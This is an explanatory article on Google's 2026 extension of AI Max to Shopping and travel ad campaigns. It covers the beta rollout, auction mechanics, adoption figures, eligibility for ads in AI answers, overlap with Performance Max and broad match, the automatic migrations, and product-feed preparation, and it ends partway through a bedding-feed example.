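# Google's Expansion of AI Max to Shopping and Travel Ads

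## What Google announced, and how its search ads work

AI Max is a set of optional features in Google Ads, the system businesses use to buy advertising on Google. Advertisers turn the features on in an existing campaign. Google's AI then chooses which searches the ad appears for, writes the ad's text to suit each search, and picks the web page that opens after a click. Advertisers used to make most of those decisions themselves. Google introduced AI Max in May 2025 for Search campaigns, which place text ads on its results pages. On 30 April 2026 it announced that it was extending AI Max to the product ads that retailers run in Shopping campaigns and to the ads that hotels, airlines and ticket sellers buy to reach travelers.

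### The announcement of 30 April 2026

Google gave its reasons in *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance*, arguing that people's search habits have changed so much that advertisers struggle to match every search with the right ad by hand. It was referring to searches that are long, conversational and individually rare. Google's *Adapt your Shopping campaigns to modern Search with AI Max* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks, "What are the best high-quality clothes for lounging?" The shopper hasn't named a product, so an ad that responds only to product names will not appear.

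AI Max for Shopping has three features meant to reach such a shopper. Text customization writes ad copy from the retailer's feed, a structured file of products, prices and attributes kept in Google's Merchant Center. If the feed records how soft a fabric is or how a garment fits, the software can use those details to answer a question about lounging. Final URL expansion picks the page on the retailer's site that best fits the search. Optimal format selection chooses whether to show a product ad or a text ad. Text customization was the only one new to Google's product advertising, since the other two already ran in Performance Max, Google's fully automated campaign type, before Google added them to the more hands-on Shopping campaigns. Retailers keep their existing controls over products and bids, and they can turn off final URL expansion, which limits the campaign to Shopping ads.

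For travel, Google announced a new kind of campaign, which *Meet travelers in the moments that matter with Search Campaigns for Travel* describes as "a single buying door" that replaces several separate ones. Travel feeds, which list items such as rooms or tickets with their prices, would move into ordinary Search campaigns. Advertisers could then use their feeds to add detail to text ads, or use keywords to target travel ads. AI Max would work alongside both, and one set of reports would cover everything.

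Google added two controls with the expansion. AI Brief, which runs on Google's Gemini model, lets advertisers write instructions in ordinary language about what their ads should say ("never mention prices" is one of Google's examples), which searches to seek or avoid, and which audiences should get which message. Advertisers see sample ads and sample searches before committing. The second control, text disclaimers, is for advertisers such as banks and drug companies that may have to include fixed legal wording in every ad. Previously, AI Max could guarantee that wording only if the advertiser gave up final URL expansion. Google said that with text disclaimers, the required text would always appear.

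Google promised text disclaimers within weeks of the announcement. It planned to release AI Brief in English for AI Max in Search campaigns over the following months, then extend it to Performance Max and AI Max for Shopping.

### What "closed beta" meant that day

Very little changed for ordinary advertisers on 30 April, because both the Shopping and the travel products started as closed betas, test versions open only to advertisers whom Google admits. AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026), which drew on a press briefing Google held that week, reported a closed beta, and Search Engine Journal warned that most advertisers might wait weeks or months for access. Google left this out of its three blog posts and wrote in the Shopping post that retailers could upgrade "in one click". The trade site PPC Land (2026) wrongly inferred from that post that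 the option was broadly available.

Google's own wording caused part of the confusion. IT Brief New Zealand's *Google expands AI Max to shopping & travel ad formats* (2026) and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) carried nearly the same sentence, in which the new products were both "now available in Search campaigns" and rolling out in closed beta, globally and in all languages. "Globally" referred to where Google might admit testers, without indicating how many.

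Advertisers usually get into a closed beta through a Google representative, who may look after either an agency or a single account, according to *Google Ads Q2 2025 Betas* by the advertising agency Workshop Digital. A shop without a representative would normally have to wait. Google's policy on beta features bars participants from publicly sharing what they learn about a beta, even when the feature itself is public knowledge, so independent results from the first testers were unlikely to appear early.

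Search Engine Roundtable later reported that the Shopping setting was appearing in more accounts, and Google opened the travel beta to sellers of activities and event tickets in July 2026.

### Auctions, keywords and feeds

Google sells ad space on its results pages through a new auction for each search. According to Google's *Auction*, written for advertisers, the software first finds all the ads whose keywords match the search. It discards those that cannot run, such as ads that are aimed at another country or break a policy. It then scores the rest. Only ads with a high enough score, known as Ad Rank, may appear, and some searches show no ads.

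One part of that score is the advertiser's bid, which is the most it will pay for a click, though it often pays less. Google also weighs the quality of the ad and its landing page, the likely effect of additions such as a phone number, and the context of the search, including the person's location, device and exact words. An ad must also meet minimum quality thresholds, and the price depends on how close the competition is. An advertiser with a relevant ad can therefore get a higher position than a rival with a bigger bid, and pay less for it. Because the auction scores both the ad and its landing page, any changes AI Max makes to them may affect where the ad appears and what a click costs, as well as how persuasive the ad is.

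In a Search campaign, the advertiser enters auctions through keywords, the words or phrases it wants to match with people's searches. Each keyword has a match type, which sets how closely a search must match it. The definitions below come from Google's *About keyword matching options*. The sample searches, for a clothing retailer with the keyword "red midi dress", are only illustrations.

- **Exact match** covers searches with the same meaning or intent, such as "midi dress in red". Despite the name, the words need not be identical.
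- **Phrase match** covers searches that include the keyword's meaning, among them more specific ones such as "red midi dress for a wedding".
- **Broad match**, the default, covers related searches that may not contain the keyword's meaning at all, perhaps "summer wedding guest outfit".

Each broader match type also covers every search the narrower types would match. Broad match may use the person's recent searches, the advertiser's landing pages and the other keywords in the same ad group to determine which searches are related. Google says it is critical to use Smart Bidding, its automated bidding, with broad match because such varied searches call for different bids. Advertisers can also block searches with negative keywords. For example, a hat shop that doesn't sell baseball hats can exclude "baseball hats".

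In a Shopping campaign, the retailer decides which products to advertise and how much to bid, but does not choose keywords. Instead, Google compares what people search for with the products in a feed the retailer supplies. If the feed contains only "linen trousers" and a price, Google has little reason to show the product to someone who wants loose trousers for hot weather. PPC Land explains that a traditional Shopping ad shows a picture, a title, a price and the shop's name, all taken directly from the feed. AI Max also uses the feed to write the ad's text.

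Travel companies had previously advertised through several separate kinds of campaign. A hotel company might run hotel campaigns built on a price feed, ordinary Search campaigns for its brand name, and a third set for flights or car rental. According to PPC Land (2026), each had its own reports, bidding method and connection to the feed. A company that wanted to know whether another $1,000 would do more good in hotel ads or in text ads had to combine the figures itself. The dedicated travel campaigns also could not use AI Max. Google had already begun to use the feeds in text ads, however. Its *Improve ad performance with Travel Feeds in Search Ads* describes a feature that adds prices, dates, ratings and pictures from the feed to search ads, which Google opened to hotels worldwide in October 2024. Search campaigns for Travel complete this merger of feeds and text ads, and Google later announced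 a plan to move the old Travel campaigns into the new type, starting in the third quarter of 2026.

Performance Max is the most automated option. The advertiser provides goals, a budget and material such as text, images and a feed, and Google decides where the ads run. In Akabas (2025), *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max*, Tal Akabas, a product director at Google, lists possible places including Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, the Discover feed and other websites in Google's ad network.

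Despite its similar name to Performance Max, AI Max is a set of features added to a campaign the advertiser already has. Google's help pages state that it is not a campaign type, and it stays within the existing campaign's kind of advertising. *The Rundown*, from the trade publication Digiday, describes it as a middle ground that uses the same underlying AI as Performance Max within a narrower scope.

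Many advertisers run both kinds of campaign, so both can be eligible for the same search. If the search is identical to one of the advertiser's eligible keywords, Google gives priority to the Search campaign. Otherwise, Google selects the ad with the higher Ad Rank.

### Conversions, CPA and ROAS

Advertisers pay for clicks, but a click alone brings in no revenue, so they tell Google Ads which later actions, called conversions, count as success. A conversion is usually a purchase for a shop, a booking for a hotel, and perhaps a phone call for a builder. Cost per acquisition (CPA) is ad spending divided by the number of conversions. Return on ad spend (ROAS) is the sales value credited to the ads divided by ad spending.

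Suppose the clothing retailer spends $1,000 in a month, and Google Ads credits its ads with 40 purchases worth a total of $4,000. Its CPA is $1,000 ÷ 40 = $25, and its ROAS is $4,000 ÷ $1,000 = 4, which many advertisers write as 400%. The next month it spends $1,000 again and gets 50 purchases, but shoppers choose cheaper dresses, so the purchases total $3,500. Its CPA has improved to $20, but its ROAS has worsened to 3.5. Whether the second month was better depends on which ratio matters more to the retailer, and a shop whose products vary widely in price will generally care more about ROAS.

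The ratios also help in interpreting Google's claims about AI Max. Google typically promises more conversions "at a similar CPA/ROAS". If CPA stays the same, the extra conversions cost as much as the earlier ones. At a CPA of $25, ten percent more purchases means 44 purchases and $1,100 in ad spending. That may be well worth it for the retailer, but the growth comes from spending more. Neither ratio accounts for the cost of making the dresses or separates incremental sales, which would not have happened without the ads, from purchases by people who would have bought anyway.

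### One search, from query to landing page

Brian Burdick, a senior director of product management at Google, announced AI Max for Search campaigns on 6 May 2025. Burdick (2025), in *Unlock next-level performance with AI Max for Search campaigns*, said a beta version would start reaching advertisers "later this month". AdExchanger dated the launch to 30 April 2025, exactly a year before the expansion, but the post Google published that day was Akabas's, about new reports for Performance Max. Google may have contributed to the error by marking AI Max's first anniversary six days early.

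In September 2025 Brandon Ervin, another product director, wrote in *Get greater control and smarter optimization with AI Max* (2025) that the AI Max beta was now open to every advertiser in the world. AI Max left beta on 15 April 2026.

Burdick gives an example of how the three original features work. A clothing brand wants to promote its summer line, and its campaign contains only exact match keywords such as "red midi dress". Someone searches for "colorful midi dresses for spring and summer". Without AI Max, the brand's ad does not appear because the search and the keyword do not mean the same thing.

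Search term matching gets the ad into the auction, where it competes like any other ad. It matches the brand's keywords to a wider range of searches, as broad match would, and uses what Google calls keywordless technology to find searches based on the content of the brand's ads and web pages. If the site has a page of summer dresses in several colors, Google can use that page to match the ad to this search even though no keyword does.

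An ad written for a red dress would look odd in response to this search. Text customization can produce a new headline and description from the landing page, the existing ads and the keywords, so the shopper might see an ad for colorful midi dresses for summer. A brand already using broad match could have reached this shopper anyway, Burdick noted, but AI Max can also adapt the ad to the search.

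When a shopper clicks the ad, Final URL expansion may send them to a different page from the one the brand chose, if Google predicts that page will work better. For example, the brand may have chosen its page for red dresses, but the shopper may land on its summer collection. Google says the page must be relevant to the search and fit the theme of the ad group, which is the set of ads and keywords the ad belongs to. The feature cannot run without text customization, because an ad about red dresses that opened a page of yellow ones would mislead the shopper.

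Switching on AI Max turns on all three, though an advertiser can then turn features off. Much of this already existed under other names. Text customization was previously called "automatically created assets", and broad match had existed for years. Dynamic Search Ads already used a website's content to find searches and write headlines. *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) describes AI Max as the next generation of that product, with more signals about what the searcher wants and more controls for the advertiser.

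Shopping campaigns received a different set of three features. Google's published list for them omits search term matching, which makes sense because these campaigns have no keywords to expand. The list instead includes optimal format selection, which is arguably the larger change, since a standard Shopping campaign had only ever served one type of ad.

### How many advertisers use it

At the April briefing, Google said that AI Max had gained "hundreds of thousands" of advertisers. The figure describes AI Max for Search, not demand for the new shopping and travel products, whose closed betas were only beginning. Ervin had used the same phrase on 15 April about advertisers "already scaling their Search campaigns with AI Max". Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q4 2025 earnings* quotes an earlier use of the phrase, from the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. PPC Land attributes that comment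 to Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer.

"Hundreds of thousands" is also very imprecise. It could mean 200,000 advertisers or 900,000, so it could stay true through months of rapid growth or none. In April, Google did not give an exact count, say how much these advertisers spent through AI Max, or explain what an advertiser had to do to be counted. A company that tried the features in one small campaign might count as much as a retailer that uses them everywhere. Google gave a firmer figure in July 2026, when it told investors that more than 500,000 advertisers had adopted AI Max, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google says AI Max unlocks billions of new monetizable searches* (2026). That figure still did not show how much they spent.

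By comparison, Performance Max had four million advertisers, Google vice president Brendon Kraham said at the April briefing, according to AdExchanger. The "hundreds of thousands" using AI Max are somewhere between a twentieth and a quarter of that number, and the July figure is about an eighth. The two groups surely overlap, since advertisers can use both products, so adding the figures would count some advertisers twice. Kraham also said that all four million could have ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of Google Search that answer with AI-written text. Performance Max advertisers do not need AI Max to be eligible there.

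The comparison makes it harder to interpret Google's other claim, that AI Max is its "fastest-growing AI-powered Search ads product". In April 2025, Akabas said Performance Max had "over one million advertisers". If Google counted the same way both times, Performance Max added nearly three million advertisers in a year, several times as many as AI Max had in total. Google's claim could still be true if it means percentage growth, since AI Max started from nothing, or if Google does not class Performance Max as a Search product, but in either case it does not measure how satisfied AI Max's users are.

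Google set September 2026 as the start date for automatically moving campaigns with certain older settings, such as automatically created assets, to AI Max. It postponed the same step for Dynamic Search Ads until February 2027 after advertisers asked for more time. The July count of half a million predates both deadlines. Counts taken after the automatic moves begin will include advertisers who never chose AI Max, so they will be weaker evidence of how many did.

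## Deciding whether an advertiser needs it

Whether AI Max would bring a retailer anything new depends mostly on which campaigns the retailer already runs, because Google sells several products that reach beyond an advertiser's keywords, and they overlap a good deal. A retailer can't judge this from adoption figures.

### Google's case

Google's case rests on what Kraham, quoted by Digiday, called "longer, more sophisticated" searches. A pool equipment shop can guess that people will search for "pool vacuum cleaners" and enter that as a keyword. It probably won't think of "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", or the many other ways to ask about dirty water.

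Shashi Thakur, who runs Google's search ads business, wrote on 28 October 2026 that searches in AI Mode are on average three times as long as traditional ones (Rijo, 2026, *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*). Google also claims that more than 60 percent of shopping searches use broad, conversational language, according to The Decoder, though that figure depends heavily on what counts as conversational.

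Google also argues that advertisers need automation to appear in its AI answers. Kraham told AdExchanger that AI Max and Performance Max are "the best mechanisms to show up in those environments", meaning AI Overviews, AI Mode and searches that begin with a camera.

Outside evidence on longer searches is mixed. An analysis in Search Engine Land found that searches of one or two words accounted for 52 percent of conversions, down from 62 percent a year earlier. But *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) examined more than 400 accounts and found no clear shift toward longer searches in the reports advertisers receive. PPC Land explains that when a search comes through one of Google's AI features, these reports may show Google's interpretation of the search instead of the words the person typed. A fifteen-word question could appear as a three-word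 term. Kerhoas's finding therefore doesn't refute Google's claim, but a retailer can't check that claim in its own account.

Ads inside AI answers were still rare in early 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Adthena, a company that monitors search ads, found them on 0.12 percent of the US searches it tracked between November 2025 and March 2026, or about one in 830. Adthena's data also contradicted the common assumption that long, conversational searches would dominate. Ads in AI answers have probably become more common since. In August 2026 the data company Similarweb estimated that nearly 30 percent of AI Mode searches eligible for ads carried one, while Adthena put the frequency of ads in AI Mode in the United States at 5.8 percent. The two companies count different things, so neither number is a reliable basis for a retailer's plans.

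### Smarter Ecommerce's objection

AI Max for Shopping could in theory catch searches a retailer would otherwise miss. But Smarter Ecommerce, a firm that advises retailers on Google advertising, argues in *AI Max is coming to Google Shopping* that broad match and full Performance Max campaigns probably cover those searches already, so Google is mainly adding overlap. The firm calls the new features "a massive upgrade" for a retailer that uses only standard Shopping campaigns and exact match keywords, and recommends "a big shrug" for everyone else.

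Smarter Ecommerce offered no measurements to support this and said it didn't yet know whether the change was good. Its argument is stronger on reach than on ad quality. Because the auction also scores the ad and its landing page, AI Max could help a shop win a search it was already eligible for through broad match. Smarter Ecommerce partly concedes this, since it likes text customization and suggests that retailers test it before the other two features.

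### Which ads can appear in AI answers

Google applies different rules to ads near an AI Overview and ads inside one. Ads above or below an AI Overview come from the ordinary auction. In July 2026, Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* listed text and product ads from Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns as eligible for those positions in all of the more than 200 markets with AI Overviews. An ad inside the AI Overview must also be relevant to the AI-written answer.

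The question about the green pool is Google's example. The person hasn't asked to buy anything, but the AI Overview may suggest vacuuming the pool. Google uses the question and that advice to infer that the person might want to buy something, then shows an ad for pool vacuum cleaners. Google calls this contextual matching.

Until autumn 2026, exact and phrase match keywords could not put an ad inside an AI Overview. Google required either broad match or a product that matches ads to searches without using keywords, such as AI Max for Search, Performance Max, Shopping campaigns or Dynamic Search Ads. In September, Google began testing exact and phrase match in AI Mode, which its Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, called "a small experiment", according to PPC Land (2026).

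Google made the change official on 28 October. Under its updated help page, exact and phrase match keywords are eligible when a search "expresses direct commercial intent", such as "pool vacuum cleaners". They remain ineligible for contextual matching on broader exploratory questions. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* that Google confirmed the new rule was live for both AI Overviews and AI Mode.

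This considerably narrows the case for AI Max. A shop with the exact match keyword "pool vacuum cleaners" no longer needs automated matching to appear in an AI answer to that search, and people who search for a product by name are presumably among the most likely to buy. AI Max can still help with exploratory questions, but so can broad match. Marvin confirmed in May 2026 that broad match keywords could reach AI Overviews and AI Mode without AI Max, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max, AI Search Eligibility* (2026).

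Standard Shopping campaigns don't need AI Max to appear in AI answers either. Google included them when it announced ads in AI Mode in May 2025, and its July 2026 help page listed them among the products that find searches without keywords. After the October update, Rijo reported that Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns all enter AI Mode automatically. The limit on exploratory questions applies to exact and phrase match keywords, which Shopping campaigns don't have, so the pool shop's ordinary product ads could already appear in the answer about green water.

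AI Max gives advertisers access to some newer ad formats. On 20 May 2026, at its annual advertising event, Google presented several formats for AI answers, including Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads. Vidhya Srinivasan, who heads Google's ads and commerce business, confirmed that they require either AI Max for Search or Performance Max with text customization, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) also recommended AI Max for Shopping to advertisers who want to make full use of them. Google was still testing the formats then, so their value to a retailer was hard to judge.

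The table shows which campaigns are eligible for ads inside AI answers. An eligible ad still has to win its auction.

| Campaign | Direct search, such as "pool vacuum cleaners" | Exploratory question, such as why a pool is green | Newer formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with exact or phrase match | Yes, since October 2026 | No | No |
| Search with broad match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopping without AI Max | Yes | Yes | No |
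| Search with AI Max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance Max | Yes | Yes | Yes, with text customization |

Where an advertiser sells and what it sells matter too. In July 2026 Google placed ads inside AI Overviews only in English and only in twelve countries, including the United States, Canada, India and Australia. It excluded sensitive categories such as alcohol, gambling, finance and healthcare. Under those rules, a wine merchant or a shop that sells only in Germany could not show ads inside AI Overviews, though AI Max could still match its ads to more searches on ordinary results pages. Ads in AI Mode ran only in the United States until 28 October, when Google added ten more countries and said that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom would follow by the end of the year.

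### Three accounts

Suppose the pool shop is considering AI Max for Shopping. What it could gain depends on the rest of its account.

A shop that runs **Shopping plus exact match only** has the most to gain. Its product ads can already appear when someone asks about a green pool, and its keywords cover people who search for a vacuum by name. But it has no text ad for the pool question, and its product ads lead only to individual products. With AI Max for Shopping, Smarter Ecommerce writes, "Your Shopping campaign is now also a Search campaign," so the shop could show the person asking about the pool a text ad and send them to a page of water treatments.

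Even so, "massive upgrade" now seems too strong. Smarter Ecommerce wrote that before exact match keywords became eligible for AI answers, and the shop has other ways to reach exploratory searches. It could add broad match keywords with Smart Bidding, without changing its ad text or landing pages. It could also turn on AI Max in its Search campaign without waiting for access to the Shopping version. AI Max for Shopping makes more sense if the shop sells thousands of products and can't realistically write keywords for them all.

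The shop's reason for using only exact match also matters. If it wanted to keep a small budget on a few reliable searches, AI Max would work against that. Google warns that AI Max will not be effective in a campaign limited by its budget, according to PPC Land. If the shop's daily budget already runs out by mid-afternoon, more matches will change which searches it pays for, but it will have no money for extra clicks.

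A shop that uses both Shopping ads and broad match keywords can already reach exploratory searches with product ads and text ads. AI Max for Shopping could still write more relevant text, choose better landing pages, and find searches for products unrelated to any of the shop's keywords. For example, a shop whose keywords all concern vacuums and pumps might gain text ads for its water-testing kits. If its keywords already cover the whole range, the gain will come mainly from better ads and pages, so text customization is the sensible feature to try first.

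Overlap is a bigger risk for this shop. When several of an advertiser's keywords or campaigns could answer the same search, Google follows an order of priority. An exact match keyword identical to the search comes first. Identical phrase and broad match keywords come next, along with identical search themes, which are phrases an advertiser gives Performance Max as hints. If nothing is identical, Google's AI picks the most relevant option, and Ad Rank settles any ties. Long questions are rarely identical to a keyword, so Google will usually choose by relevance. If Google applies the same order to text ads from a Shopping campaign, the shop will have little control over whether its broad match campaign or its Shopping campaign answers such a search.

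AI Max could then get credit for sales the shop was already making. Suppose the new text ads bring in 50 sales in a month, while sales from the broad match campaign fall from 200 to 160. The report for the Shopping campaign will show 50 extra sales, but the shop has gained only 10. Smarter Ecommerce says retailers aren't ready to turn on final URL expansion or format selection until they can write down, on one page, where the new text-ad traffic would land and which existing campaign would lose credit for it.

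An advertiser already running a full Performance Max campaign has most of what AI Max for Shopping offers. Format selection and final URL expansion came from Performance Max, and with text customization the campaign also qualifies for the newer formats. Google described AI Max for Shopping as "achieving feature parity with Search and Performance Max campaigns" in release notes for Google Ads Editor, its desktop campaign manager. If the Performance Max campaign covers every product, adding AI Max for Shopping to a second campaign for the same products is unlikely to reach many new searches. If it covers only the bestsellers, AI Max could help with the other products.

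Retailers that want only shopping ads, without Performance Max's other channels, may have a better reason to consider AI Max as a replacement. Many of them run "feed-only" Performance Max campaigns, supplying a product feed but no text, images or video, so that the campaign behaves much like a Shopping campaign. Smarter Ecommerce calls this a hack that often stops improving after a while, and it sees AI Max for Shopping as Google's attempt to fix the problem. These retailers could try moving some products to a Shopping campaign with AI Max, where they would keep automated text and matching but have more control over products and bids.

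### How optional AI Max is

Retailers can choose whether to turn on AI Max in a Shopping campaign, but Google is automatically moving Search campaigns that use certain older features to AI Max. On 5 August 2026, Google emailed affected advertisers that the first upgrades would begin on 1 September, and it expected to finish them by the end of that month.

| Older feature | What it did | Upgrade begins | AI Max features Google turns on |
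|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically created assets | Wrote headlines and descriptions | 1 September 2026 | Search term matching and text customization |
| Campaign-level broad match | Turned every keyword in a campaign into broad match | 1 September 2026 | Search term matching |
| Dynamic Search Ads | Used a website's content to find searches and write headlines | February 2027 | Search term matching, text customization and final URL expansion |

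Advertisers could avoid the September upgrade by turning off the older feature, or by switching to AI Max themselves and choosing their own settings. They can also turn off features afterward, such as search term matching, which they can control separately for each ad group. But they can't go back to the older features in their previous form.

The upgrade changes campaigns that used automatically created assets the most, although Google said the new settings would closely mirror the old ones. The old setting only generated ad text, but after the upgrade the campaign also shows its ads for a wider range of searches. An advertiser that wants the text without the extra searches has to turn off search term matching in each ad group.

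Switching from campaign-level broad match to AI Max may move sales between an advertiser's campaigns, even if the total doesn't change. Under the old setting, Google treated each broad match keyword as if the campaign also contained an exact match version. Suppose the pool shop had "pool vacuum" as a broad match keyword in one campaign and an exact match keyword in another. When someone searched for those exact words, the keyword with the higher Ad Rank entered the auction. After the upgrade, the exact match keyword takes priority. According to *Google Ads AI Max Keyword Prioritization* (Schwartz, 2026), Google tells advertisers who want to keep the old balance to add exact match copies of their keywords to the AI Max campaign. Converting the existing broad match keywords to exact match would also work, but it erases their past statistics.

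Google announced the later date for Dynamic Search Ads on 11 June. Marvin explained that Google wanted to give advertisers more time and avoid interfering with the busy fourth quarter. PPC Land (2026) links the delay to complaints about landing pages. In May, Joey Bidner, a freelance Google Ads manager, had shown that searches for three specific refrigerator models led to the right product pages under Dynamic Search Ads, but to a general page for the manufacturer under AI Max. Marvin passed the example on to Google's product team. Advertisers can create new Dynamic Search Ads campaigns until January 2027, so they can still compare the two products on their own sites.

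Turning down AI Max doesn't keep an advertiser's ads out of AI answers, and Google offers no way to opt out of those placements. Until this autumn, advertisers could avoid them by using only exact and phrase match keywords in their Search campaigns, but the October rule ended that for searches with direct commercial intent.

AdExchanger asked Kraham whether manually controlled campaigns have lasting value, or whether advertisers' choices or a decision by Google would make them obsolete. "The future is definitely more automated, no doubt about that," he replied, adding, "You have the agency and choice to use it." AI Max for Shopping is optional today, but Kraham didn't promise that the manual alternatives would survive. AdExchanger thought Shopping campaigns would probably move to AI Max eventually. Google has made a similar change before, replacing Smart Shopping, an automated product it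 introduced in 2018, with Performance Max in 2022. A retailer that relies on standard Shopping campaigns therefore has some reason to try AI Max on a small group of products while it can still turn the features off.

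## Setting up AI Max in a Shopping campaign

Most of the work of setting up AI Max for Shopping comes before turning it on, although Google calls it a one-click upgrade. A retailer first checks that its account has the setting and fills the gaps in its product feed. It then turns AI Max on, decides whether to allow final URL expansion, and leaves the campaign unchanged for at least two weeks.

### Checking for access

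In accounts that have AI Max for Shopping, the switch is in each Shopping campaign's settings. Arpan Banerjee, a paid search specialist, posted screenshots of it on LinkedIn in July 2026, and Search Engine Land's *AI Max spotted in Google Standard Shopping campaigns* described the controls they showed. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Thomas Eccel had also posted about the setting. Google had evidently widened the closed beta, but a handful of sightings can't show by how much.

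AI Max for Shopping is still in beta in early December 2026. Google's help pages described it that way in August, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Finally Shows Advertisers the Product Titles Its AI Rewrites*, and Google has announced no general release since. Google's activation page, *AI Max for Shopping campaigns*, first describes the switch as "coming to Shopping campaigns" but later as available in one click. The only reliable way to check whether the switch is available is to open a Shopping campaign.

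A retailer that doesn't find the switch can still start on the feed, since better product data helps ordinary Shopping ads too.

The AI Max setting applies to a whole campaign, so a retailer that wants to try it on only some products needs a campaign containing just those products. Moving products into a new campaign can affect their results, so the retailer should wait for those results to stabilize before turning AI Max on.

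### Preparing the feed

Retailers have always worked carefully on product titles because Google uses them to match Shopping ads with searches. With AI Max, the rest of the product feed matters more. According to TechWyse's *AI Max Is Moving Into Shopping Campaigns As Google Blurs The Line*, Google says its software extracts details such as waterproofing, stability or in-store pickup and uses them to match complicated searches. The software also uses those details to write new titles.

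TechWyse gives the example of a shopper who searches for "best breathable bedding for hot sleepers". The search describes a problem without naming a specific product, so it could lead to sheets, a duvet or a mattress cover in any of several fabrics.

Suppose a bedding shop sells a set of sheets in cotton percale, a plain weave that lets air through. The table shows two ways the shop might list the set in its feed, both invented for illustration.

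| Field | Thin entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Sheet Set 4417 K WHT | Cotton Percale Sheet Set, King, White |
| Description | King size sheet set. | Lightweight, breathable sheets in 100% cotton percale, a plain weave that lets air through. Suits warm bedrooms and people who sleep hot. Includes a fitted sheet, a flat sheet and two pillowcases. Machine washable. |
| Material | (blank) | Cotton |
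| Color | (blank) | White |
| Size | King | King |
| Product type | Home | Home > Bedding > Sheets > Percale |
| Highlights | (blank) | Breathable plain weave; fits mattresses up to 16 inches deep |
| Images | Folded sheets | Folded sheets; made bed; close-up of the weave |
| Price | $129 | $129 |
| Availability | In stock | In stock |

The thin entry is accurate and might be enough for someone who searches for "king size sheet set", but it contains nothing about fabric or heat. The full entry includes "breathable" and "sleep hot" because they are true of the sheets and shoppers use those words. The shop could find more phrases like these in its search terms report, customer reviews and questions to its staff.

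Google's feed advice for Performance Max applies here too. Google tells retailers to upload rich descriptions and images, update prices and availability if they change often, and make sure Google has approved the products they list. The "Product issues" column helps them find problems.

Some feeds are also out of date. Retailers can upload a file, send data through Google's Merchant API, or let Google import products automatically from their websites. Google says the automatic import refreshes every 24 hours, but an analysis in January 2026 found a delay of nine days, according to PPC Land. If the bedding shop cut the price of its sheets from $129 to $99 for a weekend, a nine-day delay would leave the old price in the feed until after the sale ended. A shop that relies on automatic import should compare its feed with its website before letting software write ads from the feed.

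It is best to finish the feed work some weeks before turning on AI Max. Complete feed entries could bring in more searches on their own, so a shop that made both changes in the same week couldn't tell which one had helped.

### Choosing the features

Google announced three features for Shopping campaigns, but with AI Max on, the retailer's only choice is whether to use text customization alone or add final URL expansion.

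In Shopping campaigns, text customization is "always enabled when AI Max is enabled", according to Google's *AiMaxSetting*, a reference page for developers who manage Google Ads accounts with their own software. As in Search campaigns, final URL expansion can't run without text customization. Optimal format selection requires final URL expansion, because without it Google shows only product ads.

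| | AI Max off | Text customization alone | Text customization and final URL expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product title | From the feed | From the feed or generated | From the feed or generated |
| Type of ad | Product ad | Product ad | Product ad or text ad |
| Page after the click | Product page listed in the feed | Product page listed in the feed | Product page, category page or guide |

Search advertisers can use the generated text without showing their ads on extra searches, but Google doesn't document a similar option for Shopping. A retailer that wants the new titles but not the extra searches will probably have to block those searches with negative keywords.

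**Text customization** uses details from the feed and the retailer's website to write a new product title that suits the shopper's search. It checks the title against the retailer's product data and applies filters meant to keep the wording natural and professional. It then predicts whether the new title would do better than the one the retailer uploaded. If not, the ad can keep the uploaded title.

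TechWyse quotes Google's example of a product listed as "Mens Shoe SKU 123". For a suitable search, the software might show it as "Men's Waterproof Hiking Boot". The words "waterproof" and "hiking" aren't in the uploaded title, so they would have to come from elsewhere in the feed or from the website.

The feed doesn't change, but two people who see the same boot on the same day may see different titles. According to its help page, Google uses a generated title only when it expects that title to perform better. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI-Created Product Titles Report Beta* (2026) reported different wording in Google Ads, where generated titles appear "when they're more relevant than your original titles". Google doesn't specify in either place whether "better" means more clicks or more sales, and a title could easily bring more clicks without more sales.

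**Final URL expansion** lets Google send shoppers to pages that aren't in the feed. TechWyse lists category pages, new-arrival pages and buying guides as examples. The feature also lets the campaign show text ads, which the software writes from the feed and matches to the page it chose. Google intends these ads for people who are still researching what to buy.

**Optimal format selection** then determines whether a shopper sees a product ad or a text ad. Some searches that would have shown a picture of the sheets, with a price and the shop's name, may now show a headline and description instead. A shopper who clicks on a product ad has usually seen the price already. If the text ad leaves it out, some shoppers will click, see that the sheets cost $129, and leave, and the shop will still pay for those clicks.

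On the setup screen, Google encourages retailers to use both features. Eccel noticed that the screen showed an estimate of the average increase in conversions from turning them on together. That average is a poor guide for any one shop because the result depends heavily on the shop's pages.

Starting with text customization alone leaves the product ads and product pages in place, so a fall in sales has fewer possible causes. Final URL expansion is worth adding if the shop has useful category pages or guides and no other campaign already shows text ads for the same searches.

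If a retailer turns off final URL expansion, product ads again lead to the product pages in the feed, but their titles may still differ from the uploaded ones because text customization stays on. To stop AI Max from changing titles, the retailer has to turn it off for the whole campaign, which stops all its features regardless of their individual settings.

Retailers in Performance Max have had less control over titles. Before the expansion, Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* said that Shopping ads might carry "optimized titles" based on the search even with text customization off. That page doesn't cover standard Shopping campaigns, but a retailer legally required to use exact wording should still check its live ads after turning AI Max off.

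### The bedding search with a thin feed and a full one

The two feed entries could produce quite different ads for the person searching for "best breathable bedding for hot sleepers". The outcomes below are illustrative, because real results also depend on the auction and competitors' ads.

With the **thin entry** and AI Max off, Google can tell that item 4417 is a set of king-size sheets but has no information about the fabric, so the ad probably won't appear. A rival whose feed mentions percale or linen has a better chance.

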